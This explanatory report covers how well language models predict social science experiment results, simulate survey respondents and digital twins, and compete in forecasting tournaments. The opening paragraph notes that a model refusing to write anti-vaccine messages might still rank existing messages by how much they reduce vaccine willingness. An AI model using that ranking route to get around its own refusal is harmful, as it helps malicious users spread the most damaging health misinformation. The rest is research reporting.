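Some users, including malicious ones, need only a good ranking. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media content most likely to reduce people's willingness to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley explains that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccine messages might still help someone pick the most harmful ones from an existing set.

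### One large study and 276 field experiments

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, had GPT-4 and 119 human experts forecast the results of one large experimental study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the real effects was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the experts' combined forecasts. It was 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5, so this ability appeared within a single generation of models. Because all the effects came from one study, GPT-4 and the experts might not do as well on other subjects.

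Field experiments record what people do in ordinary life, such as whether they pay a tax bill after receiving a reminder. This is usually closer to what a government wants to know than what people say, which is mostly what survey experiments record. Researchers at the University of Illinois at Chicago built an automated system around a language model to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature, and it was right 78% of the time.

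That figure is hard to translate into usefulness for policy. It measures only whether a prediction was right or wrong, so a prediction can count as right even if the predicted effect is several times too large. The experiments also came from well-known literature, which a language model's training data probably covers.

### Newer models and economics trials

GPT-4 came out in 2023, and newer models are harder to test fairly. According to Hewitt, this is because their training data include more recent studies and many of them can search the web (Miller 2025, *Social Science Moves In Silico*). Hewitt's team suggested that researchers might need an archive of studies that have never been online.

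Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, instead used studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. Economists often register a trial publicly before running it, describing the intervention and the outcomes they will measure. Vivalt collected these registrations for studies whose results first became public in 2026, nearly all of them randomised trials. She had one model write forecasting questions from the registrations and another check the questions. One question asked how much the treatments in a pricing experiment would change the share of an online shop's visitors who buy something.

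The models read the registration, without web access, and forecast each effect directly rather than playing the participants. The full sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data ended in April, could only be tested on the 862 questions from 21 papers released since May. These are the average squared errors on those papers, in squared standard deviations:

| Forecast | Average squared error |
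| --- | --- |
| Always predict zero | 0.0400 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

Without any correction for exaggeration, Astra's squared error is 47% lower than it would be if it always predicted zero. The reduction is 36% if every question, rather than every paper, counts equally.

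Half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. If the outcome is employment and half the people in the study have jobs, that is about 2.7 percentage points. The mean error was nearly twice the median, at 0.098 standard deviations, because the forecasts for a few papers were far off.

Astra's forecasts also exaggerated effects much less than GPT-4's. Vivalt fitted a line through Astra's forecasts and the reported effects and found a slope of 0.86, so when Astra forecast an effect 10 points larger, the reported effect was on average 8.6 points larger. If every forecast were twice the reported effect, the slope would be 0.5. The improvement may be due to better models, to asking for an effect directly instead of adding up the answers of imagined people, or to the different kind of experiments.

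The table also gives some evidence on whether skill at AI research carries over to predicting social science results. Fable 5 was much more helpful than Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot on speeding up a training script, but it was no better at forecasting these trials. Vivalt finds that more capable models tend to forecast better, but most of the difference is between GPT-5.1 and all the others. With 21 papers, a modest improvement could easily go unnoticed, but there is no sign of one as large as the gain in coding.

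The newer models were good at estimating their own uncertainty. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the reported effect 80% of the time. Five of the six models gave ranges that contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, while GPT-5.1's ranges contained it 65% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges also tended to have larger errors. An official could therefore act on a forecast when its range is narrow, and pay for a trial only when the range is wide and the result would change the decision.

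These ranges could also affect which policies get a trial. A risky intervention may have a lower average forecast than a cautious one but a better chance of a very large effect. When Vivalt ranked the forecasts by their optimistic end instead of their average, 21% to 40% of the top tenth changed, depending on the model. But a range can also be wide just because the study is small and its result will be noisy.

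Contamination is still possible, because economists present findings at seminars long before they publish them. Vivalt searched for early disclosures and excluded the affected studies. Vivalt also asked the models whether they recalled any results. They reported none for the remaining studies, although they did recall some from the excluded ones. When Vivalt removed the papers that each model forecast best, up to half the sample, the models still beat the average effect in the remaining papers.

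The selection of questions is probably a bigger limitation. Vivalt's process produced 14,103 questions, but about nine-tenths were dropped, mostly because the papers did not report a clearly matching result. The studies also had unusually detailed registrations, and the models tended to forecast better when the description was longer. A minister with a vague idea for a new benefit has none of this detail, which comes from experts who have already chosen a feasible intervention, whom to test it on and how to measure the outcome.

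Vivalt also compared the models with simple rules rather than with human forecasters on the same questions. An analyst working by hand might average past studies of the same intervention. In an older collection of development programmes, this method had a median error of 0.093 standard deviations. Astra's was 0.053, but the two samples differ too much to settle which method is better. Still, the comparison suggests that Astra's forecasts are accurate enough to be useful where no trial exists.

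### Behaviour, and countries outside the United States

The evidence from other countries is less encouraging, though much of it comes from weaker models. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used an experiment that tested 11 climate messages on 59,508 people in 62 countries. They gave three small, older models each participant's profile and asked the models to predict that person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and environmental action, each on a 100-point scale.

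The models predicted individual answers almost as well as two standard regressions did. But their predictions of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points on average, compared with just over 4 for the regressions. The regressions had an advantage because they were fitted to the real participants' answers. Even so, the result shows that a simulation can produce realistic answers and still be wrong about a message's effect. Across countries, the accuracy of the simulated answers was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the predicted effects (a correlation of 0.10).

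A prompt can make the simulated control group resemble the real one and still predict effects badly, which is a serious problem for anyone who has to choose a prompt before knowing the true effect. Li and Ji looked for prompts that gave the closest match between the control groups, as a careful analyst would. The best method by that standard, showing the model examples of similar respondents, made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. For environmental action, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2.

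Predictions of behaviour were worst, probably because the model overstated how closely people's actions follow their opinions. Li and Ji found that the correlation between strength of belief in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 in the real data, but 0.39 in answers simulated by GPT-4o-mini. When they rewrote messages to argue the opposite, the predicted opinions generally moved in the right direction, but the predicted actions followed no consistent pattern. A government that relied on such a model could easily mistake a campaign that only changes opinions for one that also changes behaviour.

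A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, avoided some of these errors and made others. Shao and colleagues had it simulate two experiments in which researchers told people how many people in their country support action on climate change. One involved 4,003 Americans and the other 3,361 people in 11 countries. Sonnet simulated each participant twice, in separate sessions, once with the message and once without.

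Its predictions for whether people would speak up about climate change were very close to the real effects. It predicted an effect of 0.028 standard deviations in the American experiment, where the real effect was 0.007, and 0.040 in the other, where the real effect was 0.031. But the real effects were too small to distinguish from zero, so predicting no effect would have passed the same test. Two smaller models passed it for the American experiment even though they predicted that the message would backfire.

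The American message did have a large effect, 0.351 standard deviations, on what people thought others believed. Sonnet predicted only 0.065, less than a fifth as much. It correctly predicted that people who had underestimated public support the most would change their views the most, but it underestimated the change for everyone. Halving the predictions, which would roughly correct GPT-4's exaggeration, would have made Sonnet's worse. Anyone correcting a model's predictions therefore needs to estimate the correction for that model and that kind of outcome.

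Shao and colleagues also simulated group discussions in which each of five members knew different facts and the group could find the best option only by sharing them. In the human experiment, adding an AI facilitator led groups to mention 2.9 more facts. Groups played by Sonnet already mentioned 27.2 of the 30 facts without a facilitator, so adding one could have raised the number by at most 2.8, and it raised it by 1.0. In groups played by Mistral, another model, the facilitator appeared to reduce the number of facts mentioned by 1.8.

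Sonnet's simulated people barely had the problem the facilitator was supposed to fix. Many policies exist because people forget deadlines, misread forms or keep useful information to themselves. If a model simulates citizens who do none of these things, it will probably underestimate how much such policies help.

### Training models on past experiments

All these models learned about people mainly from general text. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead trained open models on data from experiments to predict how individual participants had answered. They built the dataset, SocSci210, from 2.9 million responses by 400,491 participants in 210 experiments.

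On studies not used in training, the answers of their best model, which has 14 billion parameters, matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than the same model's answers did before this training, and 13% better than GPT-4o's. In the conference version of the paper, Kolluri and colleagues put the improvement at 36%. Either figure suggests that, at least for this task, a small amount of specialised data can help more than a stronger general model.

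A later paper, *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), found that some of what these models learn doesn't transfer to new studies. One version's average answer to each question had a correlation of 0.905 with the average human answer for studies used in training, but only 0.496 for unseen studies. Another version, trained instead on pairs of better and worse answers, reached 0.568 on the unseen studies.

Neither test measures treatment effects, and Li and Ji's results are a reason not to assume that a model that matches answers better will also predict effects better. A developer could instead reward a model for predicting the effects themselves, which would be close to a verifiable reward for an important part of policy analysis. But new experiments are scarcer than new programming problems, which a computer can generate and check automatically. Vivalt's search for new economics trials with usable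 results found 36 papers from most of a year.

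## Simulated survey respondents as a substitute for people

Ashokkumar and colleagues derived GPT-4's predictions from answers it gave while playing imagined Americans. Researchers call a set of survey answers produced this way a silicon sample. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, notes that companies such as Ipsos and Qualtrics already market simulated respondents as a supplement to real ones or a replacement for them. Simulated respondents would suit an automated researcher particularly well, because it can question a thousand of them in minutes but can't easily recruit a thousand real people.

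### Building a simulated respondent

To build a silicon sample, a researcher writes hundreds of short profiles that together mirror the population, then has the model answer the survey as each person. One profile might describe a 45-year-old woman from Ohio who has a degree and votes Republican.

A digital twin imitates one particular person. The prompt contains that person's interview transcript or past survey answers, and the model predicts how they would answer new questions. *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset introduced in a 2025 paper of the same name, contains the answers of more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Each participant spent nearly two and a half hours answering the questions. One person's answers come to about 128,000 characters, and the model can read all of them before it answers as that person.

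A simulated sample can match real respondents in one respect and fail in others. Suppose a city wants to know how residents would rate a congestion charge on a scale from 1 to 7. The simulated answers need the right average and the right spread, because an average of 4 could mean that everyone is indifferent or that half the residents strongly support the charge and half strongly oppose it. They also need the right differences between groups, such as drivers and bus passengers, and the right relations between answers, such as whether people who distrust the council are more likely to oppose the charge.

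*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially frequent errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that the simulated respondents also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

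Simulated survey respondents can be checked against election results. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* found that in 14 US Senate races, synthetic survey data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points (root-mean-square error), compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result. The gap is fairly small, but elections are a favourable case for simulation because so much has been written about how each state usually votes.

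### How closely digital twins match their humans

Digital twins scored well in two early tests. In one, twins built from two-hour interviews with about 1,000 people were 85% as accurate as the people themselves on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. In the other, twins built from Twin-2K-500 scored 88%. Because people don't always give the same answer twice, both scores are each twin's accuracy divided by how well its human could reproduce their own earlier answers. Before this adjustment, the Twin-2K-500 twins were 72% accurate.

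These ratios look less impressive when compared with a simpler method that uses only demographic facts. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), profiles built this way scored 0.74, while the interview twins scored 0.83 from the interview alone and 0.86 with survey answers added. On economic games, which measure choices about money, the twins scored 0.66.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new preregistered studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and asked each person's twin the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's and the person's answers, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83.

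| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full digital twin | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of personal answers therefore made almost no difference to accuracy. They improved the correlation across people, but only to 0.197, which is still weak. The interview study had reported a much higher correlation because it compared answers across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by predicting that everyone likes holidays and dislikes queues, as most people do, even if it can't predict how one person differs from another.

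The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were also systematically more trusting than the people they simulated, more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone, more favourable to regulating fees, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring. A government that consulted them about AI in recruitment would therefore underestimate the opposition. The twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics.

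Training-data contamination probably makes the twins look more accurate than they are on familiar material. People tend to keep whichever option is preselected for them, which is why automatic enrolment raises pension saving. The twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. Apparently, the model had learned the result of the famous experiment but could not predict the same behaviour in an unfamiliar setting.

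Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a model trained on psychology experiments, but the highest correlation from any version was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 at a different setting. Later models may do better, but this comparison gives little reason to expect general progress alone to fix the problem.

### Repeating psychology experiments with simulated participants

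Researchers have also tested whether silicon samples can tell real psychological effects from false ones. In Many Labs 2, a replication project, psychologists repeated 28 published studies with new participants, often far more than in the originals. In one study, they asked people whether they would travel 20 minutes to save $20. As in the original, people were more willing when the item cost $30 than when it cost $250.

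In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) selected the 14 studies that used only text, of which nine had replicated and five had not. Four models each produced 1,000 sets of answers per study and setting. The researchers counted a study as replicable if the simulated answers showed a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

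The headline result was an F1 score of 77%, from the small open model Mistral 7B. F1 combines the share of predicted replications that were real (83%) with the share of real replications that the model predicted (71%). Mistral gave usable answers for only 11 studies, and these percentages imply that it classified eight of them correctly. Predicting that every study would replicate would have been correct for seven and given an F1 score of 78%.

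Saynova and colleagues also showed that a narrow spread of answers can inflate an experiment's effect sizes. When simulated people all give nearly the same answer, even a tiny difference between two groups can equal several standard deviations. At low temperature, which makes a model's output less random, some simulated effects exceeded 4 standard deviations and one reached 21.6, while no effect in Many Labs 2 exceeded 2. Higher temperatures produced more variety but also more nonsense.

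Wong and Maier at the University of Warwick are repeating studies from Many Labs 2 and a replication project in management science with simulated respondents. The pilot results in their paper, *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, cover only Many Labs 2. Giving the models personas that included personality traits made the variance of their answers 2.4 times as large and raised the share of studies in which the simulation agreed with the human replication from 7.7% to 37.5%. Assuming that every original finding would replicate would still have been more accurate, since 52.9% of them did. Even with personas, agreement was only 14.3% for findings that had failed to replicate, which are the ones a researcher would most want a simulation to flag.

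A larger test suggests that false positives are the main danger. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cui and colleagues tested models on 156 psychology and management experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Saynova and colleagues found fewer false positives, perhaps partly because they counted a simulation as a failed replication when its answers varied too little to calculate an effect.

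### How the settings change the result

Anyone who builds a silicon sample must choose a model, a temperature, a prompt and the facts in each profile. These are researcher degrees of freedom, meaning defensible choices that can change a study's result. Ordinary data analysis involves them too, but with a silicon sample a researcher can generate new data with every choice.

Cummins measured how much the simulation settings matter using 85 people who had completed two questionnaires. One measured belief that people generally get what they deserve, and the other compared gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Nine models simulated all 85 people under different combinations of settings, 252 in total.

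In the human data, the two attitudes had a correlation of 0.26. In the silicon samples, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher could have concluded that the attitudes were strongly related, unrelated or opposed. Changing only the temperature could change the conclusion. With GPT-3.5, detailed profiles and one question at a time, the correlation was 0.00 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5.

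No combination worked well for everything. Combinations that ranked people more accurately on belief in a just world tended to have larger errors in the relation between the two attitudes. A researcher therefore can't assume that a sample with accurate averages or rankings also has accurate correlations.

Some of this disagreement reflects the small human sample. When Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, while the silicon samples' typical error was 0.26. That comparison makes the silicon samples look better, but the combination that most often beat the human data used no demographic information, so its accuracy did not come from simulating those particular people.

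Cummins then re-examined an influential 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues, which had used GPT-3 to simulate answers to a survey about the 2016 US election. The test was whether the simulation reproduced how strongly answers were related to each other, such as those on church attendance and voting. The strengths of these relations in the original simulation had a correlation of 0.72 with those in the human data. Cummins tried 66 combinations of settings on 500 of the respondents. In the 53 that gave usable results, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The highest correlation came from GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four models tested, although none of the four was a frontier reasoning model.

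Cummins recommends that researchers decide in advance what the simulated sample is for and how they will judge it, then report results for all plausible settings. They should choose settings on one part of the human data and test them on another, which requires a fairly large human sample. In one half of the 85 people, the best settings gave a correlation of 0.169, close to the human correlation of 0.165. In the other half, the same settings gave −0.02, while the human correlation was 0.357. The method worked much better with the 500 election respondents, where the score fell only from 0.877 to 0.804.

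### Combining predictions with human answers

In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) propose a safer use of the same predictions. They keep the human experiment and use the model only to reduce the experiment's random error.

Suppose the city randomly assigns 200 residents to read a message about the congestion charge or to read nothing, then asks how much they support it, from 0 to 100. A model predicts the answers of all 200, and of another 1,000 residents whom the city never surveys. For each group, the simplest version of the estimator is:

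adjusted average = human average + λ × (average prediction for the unsurveyed residents − average prediction for the surveyed residents)

The estimated effect is the adjusted average for the message group minus the adjusted average for the control group. The weight λ (lambda) determines how much the predictions count. These are invented results with λ set to 1:

| | Message | Control | Difference |
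| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human answers | 56 | 50 | 6 |
| Predictions for the surveyed residents | 70 | 58 | 12 |
| Predictions for the unsurveyed residents | 68 | 59 | 9 |
| Adjusted average | 54 | 51 | 3 |

The predictions are far too high, and used alone, they would give an effect of 9 or 12 points. But the estimator uses only the gap between the predictions for surveyed and unsurveyed residents. In the message group, predicted support was 70 for surveyed residents and 68 for unsurveyed ones, which suggests that the survey happened to include slightly too many supporters. The estimator therefore lowers that group's average by 2 points, and it raises the control group's average by 1.

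If the model overestimated everyone's support by another 20 points, both sets of predictions would rise by 20 and the correction would stay the same. More generally, the surveyed and unsurveyed residents are random samples of the same population, so their average predictions would be equal over many repetitions of the experiment. The correction would average zero, and the estimate would average the true effect, however poor the predictions. This requires that the model has no access to the human answers it is predicting, and that the unsurveyed residents come from the same population.

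Poor predictions can still make a single estimate noisier when λ is 1. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) therefore includes versions that choose λ from the data. If the predictions contain no information, the best λ is zero, which leaves the estimate from the human responses alone. To avoid bias, the software chooses λ using half of the participants and applies it to the other half.

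With unlimited predictions and the best λ, the variance of the estimate falls by the square of the correlation between the predictions and people's answers. A correlation of 0.7 would cut it by 49%, nearly as good as doubling the number of participants. A correlation of 0.2, about what Peng and colleagues found for digital twins, would cut it by 4%, equivalent to adding four people to every hundred.

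Adding predicted responses to human ones has improved precision only modestly. Hullman and colleagues cite a study that combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The result was as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. In two social surveys the gain was at most 14%. Asking participants the same question before the experiment may help more. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) found that in an experiment on a technology platform, a model's predictions added little precision once the analysis included each user's earlier outcome.

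Even good predictions replace few human participants. In van Loon and Kanopka's worked example, a researcher has $5,000 to spend on participants at $5 each and predictions at one cent each. The simulated predictions are much better than those of real digital twins, and using them improves the estimate's precision about as much as nearly doubling the number of participants would. But the best design still has 970 participants, compared with 1,000 in an experiment without predictions.

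### When there are no human data

The correction requires human answers to the question being studied. Researchers who have none usually rely on a less direct argument that the model should match people in this study because it matched them in earlier ones. Hullman and colleagues argue that this reasoning can't provide the guarantees researchers expect when they test a hypothesis.

Simulated respondents may match the results of earlier studies because those results were in the model's training data, which can't help with a new policy. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models did not react as people do when small changes in wording altered the meaning of a scenario. Policy proposals often differ in this way, as with a charge for entering the city centre and a charge for leaving it, which would be worded similarly but mean different things.

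Even a model that is usually right can give a badly wrong answer to a policy question if its errors are related to what the researcher is studying. Suppose 60% of renters and 40% of homeowners support a rent cap, and a city has equal numbers of each. A model predicts every homeowner's view correctly but wrongly counts a fifth of renters as supporters. It is right about 90% of residents, but it estimates support among renters at 80%, which doubles the gap between the groups from 20 points to 40. Adding more simulated residents would make the wrong figure look more certain. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which predictions that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

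A researcher without human data also can't tell which of the settings Cummins compared gives the most accurate results. An automated researcher could try all 252 combinations in an afternoon and report the one that best fitted its hypothesis. Reporting every combination would at least show where the results disagree. But agreement wouldn't prove that the answer was right, because the models could share a bias. Peng and colleagues, for example, found that digital twins were too trusting.

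Simulated publics are more useful for deciding what to ask real people. Hewitt told Miller that before testing a message about climate change or vaccines, he would simulate the experiment to inform his intuition. A simulation could also help with wording survey questions, where a mistake does little harm because real people will answer the final version. The high rate of false positives is still a problem if researchers use simulations to decide which effects to test.

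If a decision can't wait for a proper survey, a tiny one may be as good as a simulation. Peng and colleagues found that the average answer of their digital twins was typically off by 0.35 standard deviations, which they calculate is roughly the error to expect from asking ten randomly chosen people.

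## Forecasting tournaments: AI systems against the best human forecasters

Forecasts of events are easier to check than simulated opinions, because finding out whether parliament passed a law doesn't require a survey. Researchers have also compared AI systems most directly with the best people in forecasting. These people include superforecasters, whom researchers select for a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and Pro forecasters, whom the forecasting website Metaculus picks from its users for similar reasons.

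### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that parliament will raise the minimum wage this year scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it does and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and the overall score is the average across many questions. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

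Forecasters do best under this rule by giving the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is 80%, an answer of 80% has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. An answer of 95% would score almost zero if the rise went through but 0.90 if it didn't, so its expected score is 0.18, which is worse.

A Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are. Anyone can score close to zero by predicting that the sun will rise, so comparing two forecasters who answered different questions requires adjusting for difficulty.

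### The ForecastBench result

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Each round of the benchmark has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions.

A program generates the dataset questions from templates and public data series, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. An example is whether a country's inflation rate will be higher in three months than it is now. The market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. The institute considers the market questions a better test of human-like skill. They often concern one-off events that call for judgment, whereas an AI system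 can answer many dataset questions by looking up past figures and calculating how often similar changes occur.

AI systems on ForecastBench answer new questions every two weeks, but the superforecasters answered only one set, in July 2024, and the latest systems have answered none of those questions. To compare them, the benchmark subtracts a measure of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score. For market questions, this measure is the market's own Brier score on the day the forecasts were due (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). For example, if a system gives 70% to an event that happens and the market price was 60%, the system scores 0.09, the market scores 0.16, and the system's adjusted score is −0.07. A negative average means that a forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from the scores of the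 models that answered them.

AI systems improved faster than most people expected. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reported in January 2026 that superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 points, about a year's progress at the recent rate, and projected that AI would catch up in November. In a survey the institute published in February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

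The top system in July came from Cassi AI, a forecasting company. The one-sided p-value for its comparison with the superforecasters was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above them in preliminary results. The institute concludes that the overall evidence fits parity better than an AI lead.

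Cassi's system breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, retrieves recent information and discards whatever is old or irrelevant. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a final probability. In the version that Bastani and colleagues described, the forecasting models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. If the question came from a prediction platform and the final probability was far from the market price, a model could then revise the forecast.

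### The 2024 human baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with a snapshot of people from 2024. Those people worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Randomised research has found that teams of forecasters consistently do better than individuals.

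The snapshot is also small. The superforecasters answered 90 market questions, but only 57 had resolved by August 2026, and those 57 count as much towards their overall score as 521 dataset questions. The superforecasters' Brier score on the 57 was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market. The 95% confidence interval for that lead runs from 0.002 to 0.035, so the superforecasters might be barely better than the market or much better.

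The difficulty adjustment answers part of the objection. Dominus checked whether the humans got questions on which the market was easier to beat, and found that correcting for this would change their score by only 0.0006 points. But the adjustment assumes that market prices were as well informed in 2024 as in 2026, and it can't correct for the missing teamwork.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December. Good Judgment expects a new round to have the same flaw if the superforecasters again work alone and answer only once.

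### How much a market price helps

Entrants to ForecastBench see each market question with its price from ten days before the forecast is due, so a system could do fairly well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

Dominus calculated what copying is worth. These are scores on the benchmark's Brier Index for market questions, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50:

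| Forecaster | Brier Index |
| --- | --- |
| The institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The institute's test models gained about 16 points from seeing the market price, but would have scored higher by copying it. Cassi scored too far above the market price for copying to explain its lead. Even a system that submitted the newer price from the due date would have scored only about 72. The superforecasters also had the price, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

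Cassi's system still relies partly on the market. In the January version, reconsidering forecasts far from the market price improved the score by nearly 0.01 points, more than half the gap between the best AI systems and the superforecasters at the time.

This matters for policy because prediction markets cover few of the questions that officials ask. The test models' score of 51.5 understates how well AI forecasts without a market, since those models couldn't search for news. ForecastBench has no comparable figure for Cassi or any other outside entrant. A ministry that wants a forecast about a pension reform that nobody is betting on can't tell from the leaderboard how much worse Cassi's system would do without a market.

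The Financial Times tested an AI forecasting system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, going back to November 2024, and found that it did about as well as the market. According to Good Judgment, the system's explanations show that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. The newspaper concluded that it lacked the judgment to see where the market was wrong. Good Judgment adds that before the September 2025 meeting its superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, while the market's implied probability was in the low 90s and the AI system's forecast dipped below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but forecasting 100% instead of 90% for one meeting improves the Brier score by only 0.01, so it would take many meetings to show that the superforecasters have better judgment.

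### Lucky winners and leaked answers

When hundreds of systems enter, some will do well by chance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that several superforecasters raised this point in the institute's survey, and that one predicted a system would eventually pass the human score by luck alone.

Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price they had seen, and 442 of them did significantly worse. If the other 85 were all exactly as good as the market, about two of them (2.5%) would appear to beat it by luck, given a 95% confidence interval. Two did appear to beat it, Cassi and the superforecasters, but neither result remained significant after a standard correction for running so many tests.

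Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Without it, both beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. The argument is good for the superforecasters, who were always going to be the point of comparison, but weaker for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it was at the top of the leaderboard. Any luck that put Cassi there would also have helped it in Dominus's test.

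Contamination is a bigger problem for backtests, in which a system "forecasts" events that have already happened. Instructing a model to forget an outcome it saw in training doesn't reliably work, and a search limited to older pages can return an article that someone updated after the event. Several earlier claims that AI had caught up with superforecasters relied on backtests. ForecastBench uses questions about future events, so leaked answers can't explain Cassi's result. The Financial Times used a backtest but took precautions against contamination.

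### Metaculus and its Pro forecasters

Metaculus collects new human forecasts for its comparisons, so its human baseline doesn't become outdated. Its FutureEval tournaments give the same questions to forecasting bots and to ten Pros. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions and the Pros answered 99 of them (Wilson 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). The Pros had three days for each question and could read and comment on one another's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the Pros' answers.

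Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten Pros into one team forecast and did the same for ten bots. It chose the bots that had done best on the 198 questions the Pros didn't answer, so a bot couldn't get onto the team by being lucky on the questions used to compare the two teams.

The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability that the bot team gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability that the Pro team gave it. If an event happens after the bots gave it 72% and the Pros 80%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.72 ÷ 0.80) = −10.5. Zero would be a tie. The third column below converts each season's average back into a rough difference in probability:

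| Season | Bots' average score | Probability bots gave to the actual outcome, compared with Pros |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The bots made no clear progress for a year and then almost closed the gap with the Pros. Good Judgment's reply to the ForecastBench announcement in July cited the Pros' large lead in Metaculus's tournaments. That was a fair summary of the results up to 2025, but it didn't include the spring results, which Metaculus published in September.

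*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer difference of 0.26 points between bots and Pros. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would turn up in 93.5% of tournaments like this one. The p-value is not the probability that they are equally good. A tournament with few questions or very erratic results could easily produce a high p-value even if one side were much better.

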